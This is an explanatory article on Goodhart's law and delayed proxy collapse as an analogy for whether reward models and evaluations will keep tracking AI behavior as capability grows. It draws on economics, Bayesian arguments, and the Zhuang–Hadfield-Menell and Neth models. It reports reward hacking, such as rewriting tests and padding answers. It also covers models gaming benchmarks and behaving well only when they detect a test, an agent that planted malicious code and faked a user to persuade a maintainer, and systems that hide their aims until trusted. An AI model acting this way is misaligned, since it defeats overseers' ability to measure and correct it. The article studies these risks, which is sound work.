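# Delayed proxy collapse in institutions as an analogy for AI capability growth

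## The analogy and the ideas behind it

Delayed proxy collapse occurs when a measurable stand-in for something people care about tracks it for a long time and then stops. European regulators, for example, judged new cars by a laboratory emissions test whose results stayed fairly close to emissions on the road for years before the two diverged. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety see such cases as a warning. Developers train AI systems on scores that stand in for good behavior, and they check the finished systems with tests that stand in for ordinary use. They ask whether these stand-ins would still match the behavior developers want if the systems became much more capable, or whether they match now mostly because the systems cannot yet find and use the gaps between the two.

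The *target* is what people actually care about, such as low emissions on the road or honest help from an AI system. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target, such as a laboratory result, an exam grade or a reward score. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a person, firm or training process pushes to raise the proxy. *Capability* is the range of ways to raise the proxy that a system can find and carry out. Capability can rise without any change in pressure, though the two are easily confused. A student who badly wants a higher grade but knows no way to get one except studying is under high pressure and has low capability, so the grade is still a decent guide to what the student has learned. If the same student is given the answer key, the pressure stays the same, but the grade no longer shows what the student has learned.

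People rely on proxies because the target is usually slow, expensive or impossible to observe, and a proxy always leaves out some part of the target. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic publishing. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody has that information in time, so the publication records that universities use for hiring can't include it. A standardized test is also incomplete because it has room for only a limited number of questions.

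### Goodhart's law and its wordings

The trouble this causes is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Central banks then wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style account in Goodhart's own voice that a central-banking blog posted without naming its author, each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst in the measures the central banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity" "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The account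 calls this a throwaway line that rested on limited observation. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) traces a firmer version, without the words "tend to", to a 1984 publication by Goodhart.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the claim with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would probably fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on the customs and policies in force when the data were collected, so it could not be used to predict what would happen once someone deliberately changed one of the variables.

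The sentence most people now know as Goodhart's law came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is a number that people have to hit, or, in the vocabulary above, a proxy under pressure. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

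Goodhart's claim is about prediction and control. A policymaker has seen two quantities move together and tries to steer one by means of the other. Strathern's claim is about evaluation, where people know which number they will be judged by and adjust their behavior. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) draws a similar distinction between Goodhart, who noticed that inferences about a system break down when its rules change, and the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw participants exploiting the metrics applied to them.

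The choice of wording matters for delayed collapse. Read literally, Strathern's sentence allows no delay, because a measure goes bad as soon as it becomes a target. A metric that still works after people have chased it for ten years is a counterexample. Goodhart's wording implies an initial period of agreement between measure and goal, because a regularity must exist before it can collapse, but it doesn't specify how long the regularity will last under pressure. Writers on AI safety tend to use a version closer to Strathern's. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, for instance, says that a proxy that becomes "the target of optimization pressure" will "cease to be a good proxy", but doesn't specify when.

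Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, offer something more exact. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they describe four mechanisms. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only a noisy proxy:

proxy = target + noise

Selecting the cases with the highest proxy scores also selects for noise that happened to raise those scores. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the target and noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A case that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, only 2 points above average on the target. But this gap exists from the start, and in this simple model cases with higher scores are still better on average, so the effect alone cannot explain a proxy that works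 for years and then fails.

The extremal mechanism can produce a delayed collapse. Selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge that may always have been accurate meets wind too strong for it to register correctly. In the causal mechanism, the person acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. In the adversarial mechanism, someone else with different aims breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The AI analogy relies mainly on the extremal and adversarial mechanisms, since both can have no effect until there is enough pressure or an able enough opponent.

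### How reward models and evaluations work

A *reward model* is an AI model whose job is to score another model's answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that already answers questions. They collect different answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train a second model, usually starting from a copy of the first, to give every answer a single number *r*, with higher numbers for the answers people liked better. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

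P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Once the reward model works, the developers feed the language model a stock of prompts, let it write several answers to each, score the answers, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They repeat this many times over. Most versions of the method also subtract a penalty, so that the training process maximizes

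reward score − β × KL distance

where KL distance measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert's reason for such restraints is that the reward is "at best a proxy objective".

Training samples enormous numbers of answers, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that collecting live human feedback on all of them would cost too much. Developers therefore use a reward model, which estimates human judgment from a limited set of comparisons, and training optimizes that estimate as if it were the goal.

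Changing the source of the score does not remove the difficulty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts AI judges and automatic checkers as proxies, alongside reward models built from human preferences. An AI judge passes on its blind spots to the model it scores. A checker that tests only the final answer to a mathematics problem rewards a lucky guess with invented working as much as a sound derivation. According to the paper, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where the score can mislead. This is the extremal mechanism again, and in experiments the reward model's score has kept climbing while a more trusted score peaked and then fell.

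An AI *evaluation* is a test that developers or outsiders run on a model to learn what it can do or how it is likely to behave once people use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents evaluation as the necessary check on the reward model, because a high reward score is not enough. It recommends that developers examine the final system with human judgments not used in training, prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, safety tests, and checks on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

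Evaluations are also proxies. The target is a model's behavior in all the situations users will create, including many that do not exist yet, but a test covers only a sample of situations its designers thought of. Optimization pressure usually reaches evaluations indirectly. Even if developers never train on the test questions, they compare versions of a model by their results, keep the versions that do well, and change the training when the results are poor. A capable model might also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. Its good behavior in the test would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

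### The argument

With these pieces in place, the analogy comes to four steps:

1. Some institutional metrics tracked their targets for years and then failed.
2. They failed when the people or firms under measurement became able, or willing, to exploit them.
3. AI systems are gaining the ability to exploit the reward models and evaluations that developers use.
4. So the present agreement between those proxies and intended behavior may not last.

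The conclusion is modest because it gives neither a date nor a probability. Step 1 cannot be used to estimate the probability, because it lists only metrics that worked for a while and then failed, and omits those that kept working. There is already a fair amount of evidence for step 3. Wang and colleagues describe exploits that range from padding answers with extra words to rewriting the tests meant to check a program. The argument depends mostly on step 2, the only step that connects the institutions to the AI systems. If the old metrics failed for some other reason, growing capability is the wrong thing to watch, and the historical cases are much less relevant to AI.

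### What can change before a collapse

Step 2 does not distinguish between "able" and "willing", and it omits the possibility that neither changed. Before a proxy fails, capability may have grown, incentives may have grown stronger, or the environment may have changed while everyone behaved much as before.

Goodhart has since helped to put capability and incentives into a single formula. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest past data and then publishes it. A lender's credit score would be an example. Future applicants know the rule and can doctor their own data, at a cost. In the simplest case the cost rises with the square of the doctoring, and an applicant inflates each item by

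*a* = *w* / *c*

where *w* is the weight the rule gives to the item and *c* is how steeply the cost of faking it rises. If the statistician takes no account of this, the item pushes the prediction too high by *w*²/*c*. A larger *w* is a stronger incentive. A smaller *c* means that faking has become easier, which is the nearest thing in the model to greater capability. With *w* at 1 and *c* at 100, the error is 0.01 and nobody would notice it. If *c* falls to 1, the error is a hundred times larger. The honest past data look exactly the same in both cases, so no amount of staring at them will reveal which one the statistician is in. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the statistician can correct for the doctoring, but in their model the statistician knows *c*. No AI developer has that number for a system that does not exist yet.

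The best example of a change of surroundings comes from the monetary statistics that Goodhart himself worked on. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, Hacche took equations fitted to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and tested them on the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money, underpredicted its growth in nine of the ten, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. For companies' holdings, the error passed 11% in the third quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, missed significantly in only two quarters. Hacche mainly blamed a 1971 reform that abolished ceilings on bank lending and ended the banks' agreements on interest rates. Banks began competing for large deposits, which made holding money more attractive. On this explanation, nobody was gaming the M3 figure. The history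 behind Goodhart's law is therefore at least partly about new rules, and it fits step 2 rather badly.

The distinction carries over to AI. If growing capability breaks proxies, a long record with weaker systems is weak evidence about stronger ones. If incentives break them, training harder against the same reward model could be enough, even if the model gains no new ability. If changes in surroundings break them, evaluations can become inadequate even for a model that never changes, because users start giving it jobs that the tests did not cover, such as working unsupervised for days with access to a company's files.

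The date of a collapse can also be misleading, because people sometimes don't measure the target until long after the proxy has diverged from it. The failure then looks sudden, though the relationship may have decayed slowly or may never have been good. Only checks against the target show whether the proxy agrees with it, however long the run of good proxy readings. If developers compare a reward model with careful human judgment twice a year, they have only two observations a year of whether the two agree, even if the model scores millions of answers in between.

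People who accept all of this still disagree about what to expect. Some think a long record of agreement between proxy and target gives little assurance, because systems too weak to exploit the proxy would produce the same record whether or not stronger ones could exploit it. Others argue that economic research on delegation, in which one party relies on another who knows more, gives no reason to expect a collapse as the better-informed party becomes more capable. A third group thinks that proxy and target drift apart gradually and that developers can measure the gap as it opens.

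## The view that a long record of agreement gives little assurance

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on human feedback, describes how proxies could serve people well for a while and then fail them. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to make society much better at reaching easily measured goals than other goals.

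People would try to harness this power by building proxies for what they care about. A company's profits stand in for the value it gives its customers, and the number of complaints stands in for how well the police do their job. In Christiano's story, these proxies become less reliable over time. Profits eventually come mostly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft, and complaints fall because the police hide their failures and suppress complaints. At first people notice such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But as the whole system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, and people have to leave them to trial and error too. Trial and error requires something easy to measure, so people end up using a proxy to guide the repairs as well. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they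 really would be getting richer for a while.

On this account, a long record of agreement reflects the work of everyone who kept patching the proxy. If ten years of audits have kept a crime statistic accurate, the auditors could keep up with the police officers of those years, but they might not keep up with something much better at finding loopholes. Christiano took a similar view of AI training in *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 podcast interview (Patel, 2026). He expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, as would fixes for *reward hacks*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are.

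*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why people might keep using AI systems that had gone wrong. A police chief who gives up a cheap predictive algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose the next promotion, so nobody wants to go first. Companies that profit from the systems will lobby to keep them. People will honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the official figures will look excellent and critics will have little more than a vague unease to point to. Society may come to depend on AI as it now depends on electricity, while people stop learning the skills they would need to replace it. Finally, the AI systems may resist changes that would lower their scores. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thought dependence and resistance mattered most.

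Clarke's closest historical match is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by trading land for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. British and Māori aims overlapped at first, but they diverged once the British had established themselves, and the British turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which the same pressures did not lock anyone in.

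The economist Robin Hanson objected that research on delegation gives no reason to expect the outcome Christiano forecasts. Even without that forecast, however, a simple point about evidence gives reason to doubt that a long record of agreement offers much assurance.

### What a hundred passes are worth

Suppose a developer has a proxy that might be sound or might be fragile. A sound proxy keeps tracking its target however capable the systems become. A fragile one tracks it up to some level of capability and then stops. The developer has checked the proxy against the target 100 times, always with systems below that level, and it has passed every time. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this record on the odds:

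odds after (sound : fragile) = odds before × P(100 passes if sound) / P(100 passes if fragile)

A proxy that will stay reliable and one that will fail only under more capable systems both pass every test that weak systems can give them. The probability of a pass is therefore 1 in either case, and no number of passes changes the odds that the proxy is reliable.

But the odds don't get worse. A developer who had good reason to start at 9 to 1 in favor of the proxy can stay at 9 to 1. On this argument, the record adds no assurance, so any confidence in the proxy has to come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of why it works.

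A record of agreement is evidence that a proxy is not fragile if a fragile proxy would sometimes fail early. The table assumes even starting odds and independent tests.

| Chance that a fragile proxy fails any one early test | Chance that it passes all 100 | Odds after 100 passes (sound : fragile) | Probability that the proxy is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.1 : 1 | 52% |
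| 1% | 37% | 2.7 : 1 | 73% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 169 : 1 | 99.4% |

A record of 100 passes is excellent evidence that a proxy is not fragile if that early failure rate is nearer to 5%, because a fragile proxy would usually have failed at least once by then, but it is almost no evidence if the rate is nearer to 0.1%. People who disagree about the value of a track record may be disagreeing about this number.

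The table also overstates the assurance a long record gives, because it assumes that every fragile proxy fails early at the same rate. Suppose instead that one fragile proxy in five gives early warnings and the other four give none. Enough passes will rule out the first kind, which raises the probability that the proxy is sound from 50% to about 56%. More tests on weak systems cannot raise it further.

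Testing a series of increasingly capable models is more useful than testing one model repeatedly. Suppose the odds that a proxy is sound again start even, and that a fragile proxy is certain to fail within the next ten generations of models, with each generation equally likely. After five generations without a failure, the probability that the proxy is sound has risen from 50% to 67%. But the chance of a failure in the next generation has also risen, from 5% to nearly 7%, because a fragile proxy must now fail within the five generations that remain. This second increase depends on the ten-generation deadline. If a fragile proxy had the same small chance of failing in every generation, with no deadline, each success would make failure in the next one less likely.

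AI developers do use this kind of record. In its *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its own models, Anthropic claims that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) This is one of several supporting claims, and others rest on how the company trained the models and on direct assessments of them. Anthropic lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

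In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the good record so far is mostly due to limits that developers are working to remove.

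There is some evidence that fragile proxies fail early. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on a test that Christiano described at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In the test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then created a fake user to help convince the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. The incident came to light, and the model involved is still far from superintelligent, which favors the lower rows of the table. It also means that developers' records contain failures and repairs rather than 100 straight passes, and the passes that follow a repair are harder to interpret.

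### Passes by systems that can recognize a test

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Suppose developers catch their models deceiving people, change the training, and see fewer cases. The models may have become less deceptive, or they may have become better at deception or at judging when they would be caught. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while cycling officials caught many competitors using drugs. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used drugs throughout and had run the most sophisticated doping program the sport had seen.

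All three explanations predict fewer observed failures, so the improvement alone can't distinguish between them. Greater skill can even make the record cleaner. The weak systems in the earlier calculation passed because they could not exploit the proxy, whereas a capable system might pass because it can tell which exploits the testers would notice. Karnofsky does see some value in a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it, if people can audit enough of its work that it rarely expects to.

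A model that behaves well while people are in charge may not do so once they no longer are. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who divides his realm according to how warmly his daughters profess their love. Two of them show their contempt once he has handed over his power. Nobody can realistically test how a model would behave after such a handover without actually giving up control.

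Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research, where a test crash gives a pretty good idea of what would happen in a crash on the road. The nearest exception is Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out because they could measure emissions on the road and understand the device that produced the false readings. They might be able to do neither with a powerful AI system, because a live test of whether it would seize control is too dangerous to run, and the inner workings of these systems are still hard to understand.

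Karnofsky also worried about a "lab mice" problem. The AI systems of the time were mostly too weak to deceive their supervisors, so researchers could not study the behavior they feared, much as medical researchers would be stuck if they could experiment only on mice. This is the closest match to the 100 uninformative passes. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, and it has since eased. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports another of the Toronto lectures, in which Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This gives researchers behavior to study, but it also makes the Lance Armstrong problem worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but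 it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a formal version of the same worry in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treating a test as a finite set of interactions and each possible account of a model's aims as a hypothesis about how it would behave in every situation. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a test if they give the same probability to every result the test could produce. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as evaluation-aware whenever its behavior depends on a signal that is statistically related to the test. The signal can be imperfect, and the dependence need not be strategic, so a model that has merely overfitted to the style of test questions also qualifies. Santos-Grueiro proves, under explicit assumptions about how flexible the model is and how much the evaluator can observe, that good behavior in such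 a test cannot single out one hypothesis. Several remain, and some of them differ widely outside the test.

Santos-Grueiro then built an example, using ordinary supervised training on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. The trained model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when equivalent prompts lacked those signs. The example proves that such a model can exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often normal training produces one, because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way. Tests are still useful despite the theorem, because they can find violations and show that certain bad behavior does not occur under the conditions they cover. Santos-Grueiro argues that to narrow the possibilities further, evaluators need evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs, such as information about what happens inside it.

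### Why a proxy that leaves something out may be fragile

None of this gives a reason to think that any particular proxy is fragile in the first place. Proponents of the view can find one in a mathematical model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, the state of the world consists of several features that people care about. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so past some point one feature can grow only if another shrinks. Each feature also has a minimum value. A person gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

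Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes it, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. True value is highest, at 20, when all four features are at 5. If no feature can fall below zero, maximizing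 a proxy that weights revenue and engagement quality equally puts those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model with an even simpler example. There are two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and together they must satisfy

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

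True value is *x* + *y*, but beauty (*y*) is hard to measure, so the proxy is just *x*. The best achievable state has both features at about 3.32, for a value of about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy pushes *y* to zero, which leaves 2^*x* = 19, so *x* and true value both end at about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2), in which case maximizing the proxy was better than doing nothing.

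Neth compares only the starting and end points. The route between them depends on the optimizer, but one natural route lets *y* fall only when the resource limit forces it to. From (3, 3), it looks like this:

| Proxy (*x*) | Omitted feature (*y*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

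By the time *x* reaches 4, the proxy has made 80% of all the progress it can make, and true value is no lower than at the start. The net loss all comes in the last quarter of a point of *x*. Each further increase in *x* reduces *y* by more than the one before, so the loss occurs without anything new happening at *x* = 4 or anyone beginning to cheat. From (2, 2), the same kind of route raises true value to 6 before it drops to 4.25, so the small overall gain hides a much larger fall from the peak.

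### When maximizing the proxy does harm

The start at (2, 2) shows that driving the omitted features to their floors need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which it would be. Neth calls their condition *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of value, the states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Because the set is bounded, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or lowers value below the chosen level.

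Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when Compactness holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome if some omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, maximizing *x* would end with a true value of about −5.7, regardless of the starting state.

Neth constructs a case without Compactness by changing the resource limit to *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true value to *x* + 2*y* and the proxy to *y*. Without the floors, someone could keep trading *x* for *y* indefinitely and never be worse off. With floors at zero, maximizing the proxy leads to *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which is also the best state by the true measure, so maximizing the proxy does no harm even though it omits *x*, which people value.

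Neth objects that Compactness is too weak, because it shows only that proxy optimization *would* be harmful if the floors were low enough. Starting from (2, 2) with a floor of zero, Compactness holds and the world still ends up better off. Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that has a lower limit, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. As an example, Neth passes *x* + *y* through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and maximizing *x* still leads to the same poor corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

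Neth suggests two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state, because it drives all the omitted features to their floors. The example meets this condition, since *y* is 3.32 in the best state. But Minimal Balance guarantees only that the result will be worse than the best state, and it may still be better than the starting state.

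*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. With *y* at zero, the highest attainable value is 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where the value is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. Where Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. If its papers now have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it, then maximizing the count will leave the department's research worse than it is today.

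Neth prefers these conditions partly because they apply to the actual floors and partly because they require less precision about value. Rescaling the measure of value can break Compactness even if it keeps the order of states, because it can change the distances between them, as the sigmoid does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against each other. Few people could put a number on the value of a society or of an AI model's conduct, but many would say that some outcomes are worse than the present.

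The two conditions also correspond to two ways of measuring the damage. Maximizing *x* loses about 2.4 units of value compared with the best possible state, which Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. This is also the most value that anyone should give up for the ability to optimize true value directly. The actual proxy loss, measured from the starting point, is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

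Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model the repairs in Christiano's story. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and replaces the proxy, choosing the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value then keeps improving up to a point, as long as the system does not waste resources or change the world too quickly for the person to react. Neth doubts that people could measure enough to do this, but the speed condition gives a precise reason why repairs that worked with slow systems could stop working with fast ones, even if the people making them are just as competent.

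These results don't establish when the failure will come. As Neth stresses, they describe where optimization ends in the long run, and any claim about how soon it gets there needs further assumptions about the path it takes. They don't imply a period of agreement either, because Actual Balance is compatible with true value falling from the first step. In the worked example, the delay comes from spare resources. The starting point (3, 3) uses 16 of the 20 available units, so *x* can grow for a while without reducing *y*. Starting at (2, 2) uses only 8 and allows a longer period of agreement. The model also assumes that optimization continues to the maximum. A developer who stopped at *x* = 4 would do no harm from either starting point, but we can't tell from the theorems whether today's training is nearer to 3.5 or to 4.2.

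## The view that research on delegation gives no reason to expect collapse

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson answered Christiano's forecast by pointing to the economics of delegation. Economists call whoever hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The two usually want somewhat different things, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent's gain from this is called an *agency rent*. The principal may also get less of what they wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that economists' "agency costs" also include what the principal spends on structuring and monitoring the work.

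An AI system's reward corresponds to a worker's pay. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract. Developers intend the reward function to give the right reward in every state of the world, as a complete contract would.

A small example shows where a rent comes from. A job is worth $100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent who works hard succeeds 90% of the time, at a cost of $12 in effort, and an agent who slacks off succeeds 30% of the time at no cost. A principal who could watch the agent would pay $12 for hard work and keep $78 of the expected $90. A principal who sees only the result has to offer a bonus for success, and the smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile solves

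0.9 × bonus − 12 = 0.3 × bonus

The bonus is $20, so the agent collects $18 on average for $12 of effort. The extra $6 is the agency rent. The principal keeps $72, which is less than $78 but much more than the $30 they could expect without a bonus.

### Losses that grow with the activity

If every dollar amount in the example becomes ten times larger, the rent rises to $60 and the principal keeps $720. Hanson finds it plausible that delegation to AI works roughly like this. As the systems become more capable, both people and the systems gain more, and the value lost to imperfect delegation grows in proportion. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting something much stranger, that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up catastrophically worse off than before.

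Hanson knew of nothing in the academic literature that supports the prediction of collapse, though that literature is large (Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent"). Economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson calls "infinitely smart", and these agents typically earn only limited, modest rents. The agent in the example above already calculates perfectly, so making it smarter would not raise its rent.

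### What makes delegation harder

Hanson does say that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of their relevant information and actions, when information about outcomes is noisier, and when luck plays a larger part in whether effort succeeds. It also gets harder when either side is more impatient or more afraid of risk, when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily, and when principals can make more drastic threats. If hard work in the example succeeded only 80% of the time and slacking 40%, the bonus would have to rise to $30, and the rent would double to $12.

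Greater capability could change some of the things on the list, even though intelligence isn't one of them. Hidden action is the most likely to change. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give several reasons why a person can't fully observe an AI agent. Its computations are hard to read, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Monitoring also stops being practical once checking the work takes longer than doing it. When they wrote, in January 2026, AI systems could complete tasks that take people about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. This matters even if agents become no more devious, because people give more capable agents longer jobs, which contain more steps that nobody checks.

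In the discussion under Hanson's post, Christiano said that economists would usually treat greater intelligence as more information. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that smarter agents have no obvious reason to have much more of it. His claim may be true of two people doing the same job, but it is less convincing if the smarter agent gets a job that its principal can't follow.

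AI systems are easy to copy, so agents become less unique and a principal can make them compete, which should lower rents. But copies of one model might also cooperate with each other more easily than human contractors would. There is no clear reason to think capability makes outcomes noisier, and an agent's patience and attitude to risk probably depend more on how developers train it than on its capability.

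Rauba and colleagues also use two standard terms from this literature. *Moral hazard* is hidden action after a deal, such as an employee shirking, while *adverse selection* is hidden information before it, such as a seller concealing a used car's faults. They apply adverse selection to an AI system that conceals its aims until people give it more autonomy, then uses that autonomy for its own ends. This would produce delayed collapse, since the system's record would look good until the handover. Rauba and colleagues want AI researchers to adapt economists' remedies for adverse selection, including screening and warranties, but admit that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a language model.

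### The rich child and the advisers

Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with a more capable adviser, or if the whole pool of advisers became more capable, and he suspects the child would do better.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. As a commenter pointed out, such examples are weak evidence by themselves, because advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. It would be more useful to know whether child rulers were deposed more often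 than adults, but Armstrong didn't make that comparison.

Armstrong argues more broadly that the economic literature mostly covers settings where courts and rivals punish an agent who goes too far. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise stress that human contracts are incomplete and depend on an external structure. If powerful AI systems could escape punishment, a finding of modest rents under working institutions would not apply to them. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who studied Hanson's argument in 2020 with help from several economists, thought this objection was weaker than it looks, because people who could not enforce agreements with AI systems would notice and stop using them. Clarke's reasons why people might keep using failing systems make that less certain.

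Christiano changed the example so that the child loses out when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the competition between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for a child to follow. The child then has to leave more and more decisions to advisers. Each decision to delegate might still be a good one, given what the neighbor is doing. Hanson wanted a concrete model in which two competitors both end up worse off because the agents available to them have become smarter.

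### Carlier and Davidson's answer

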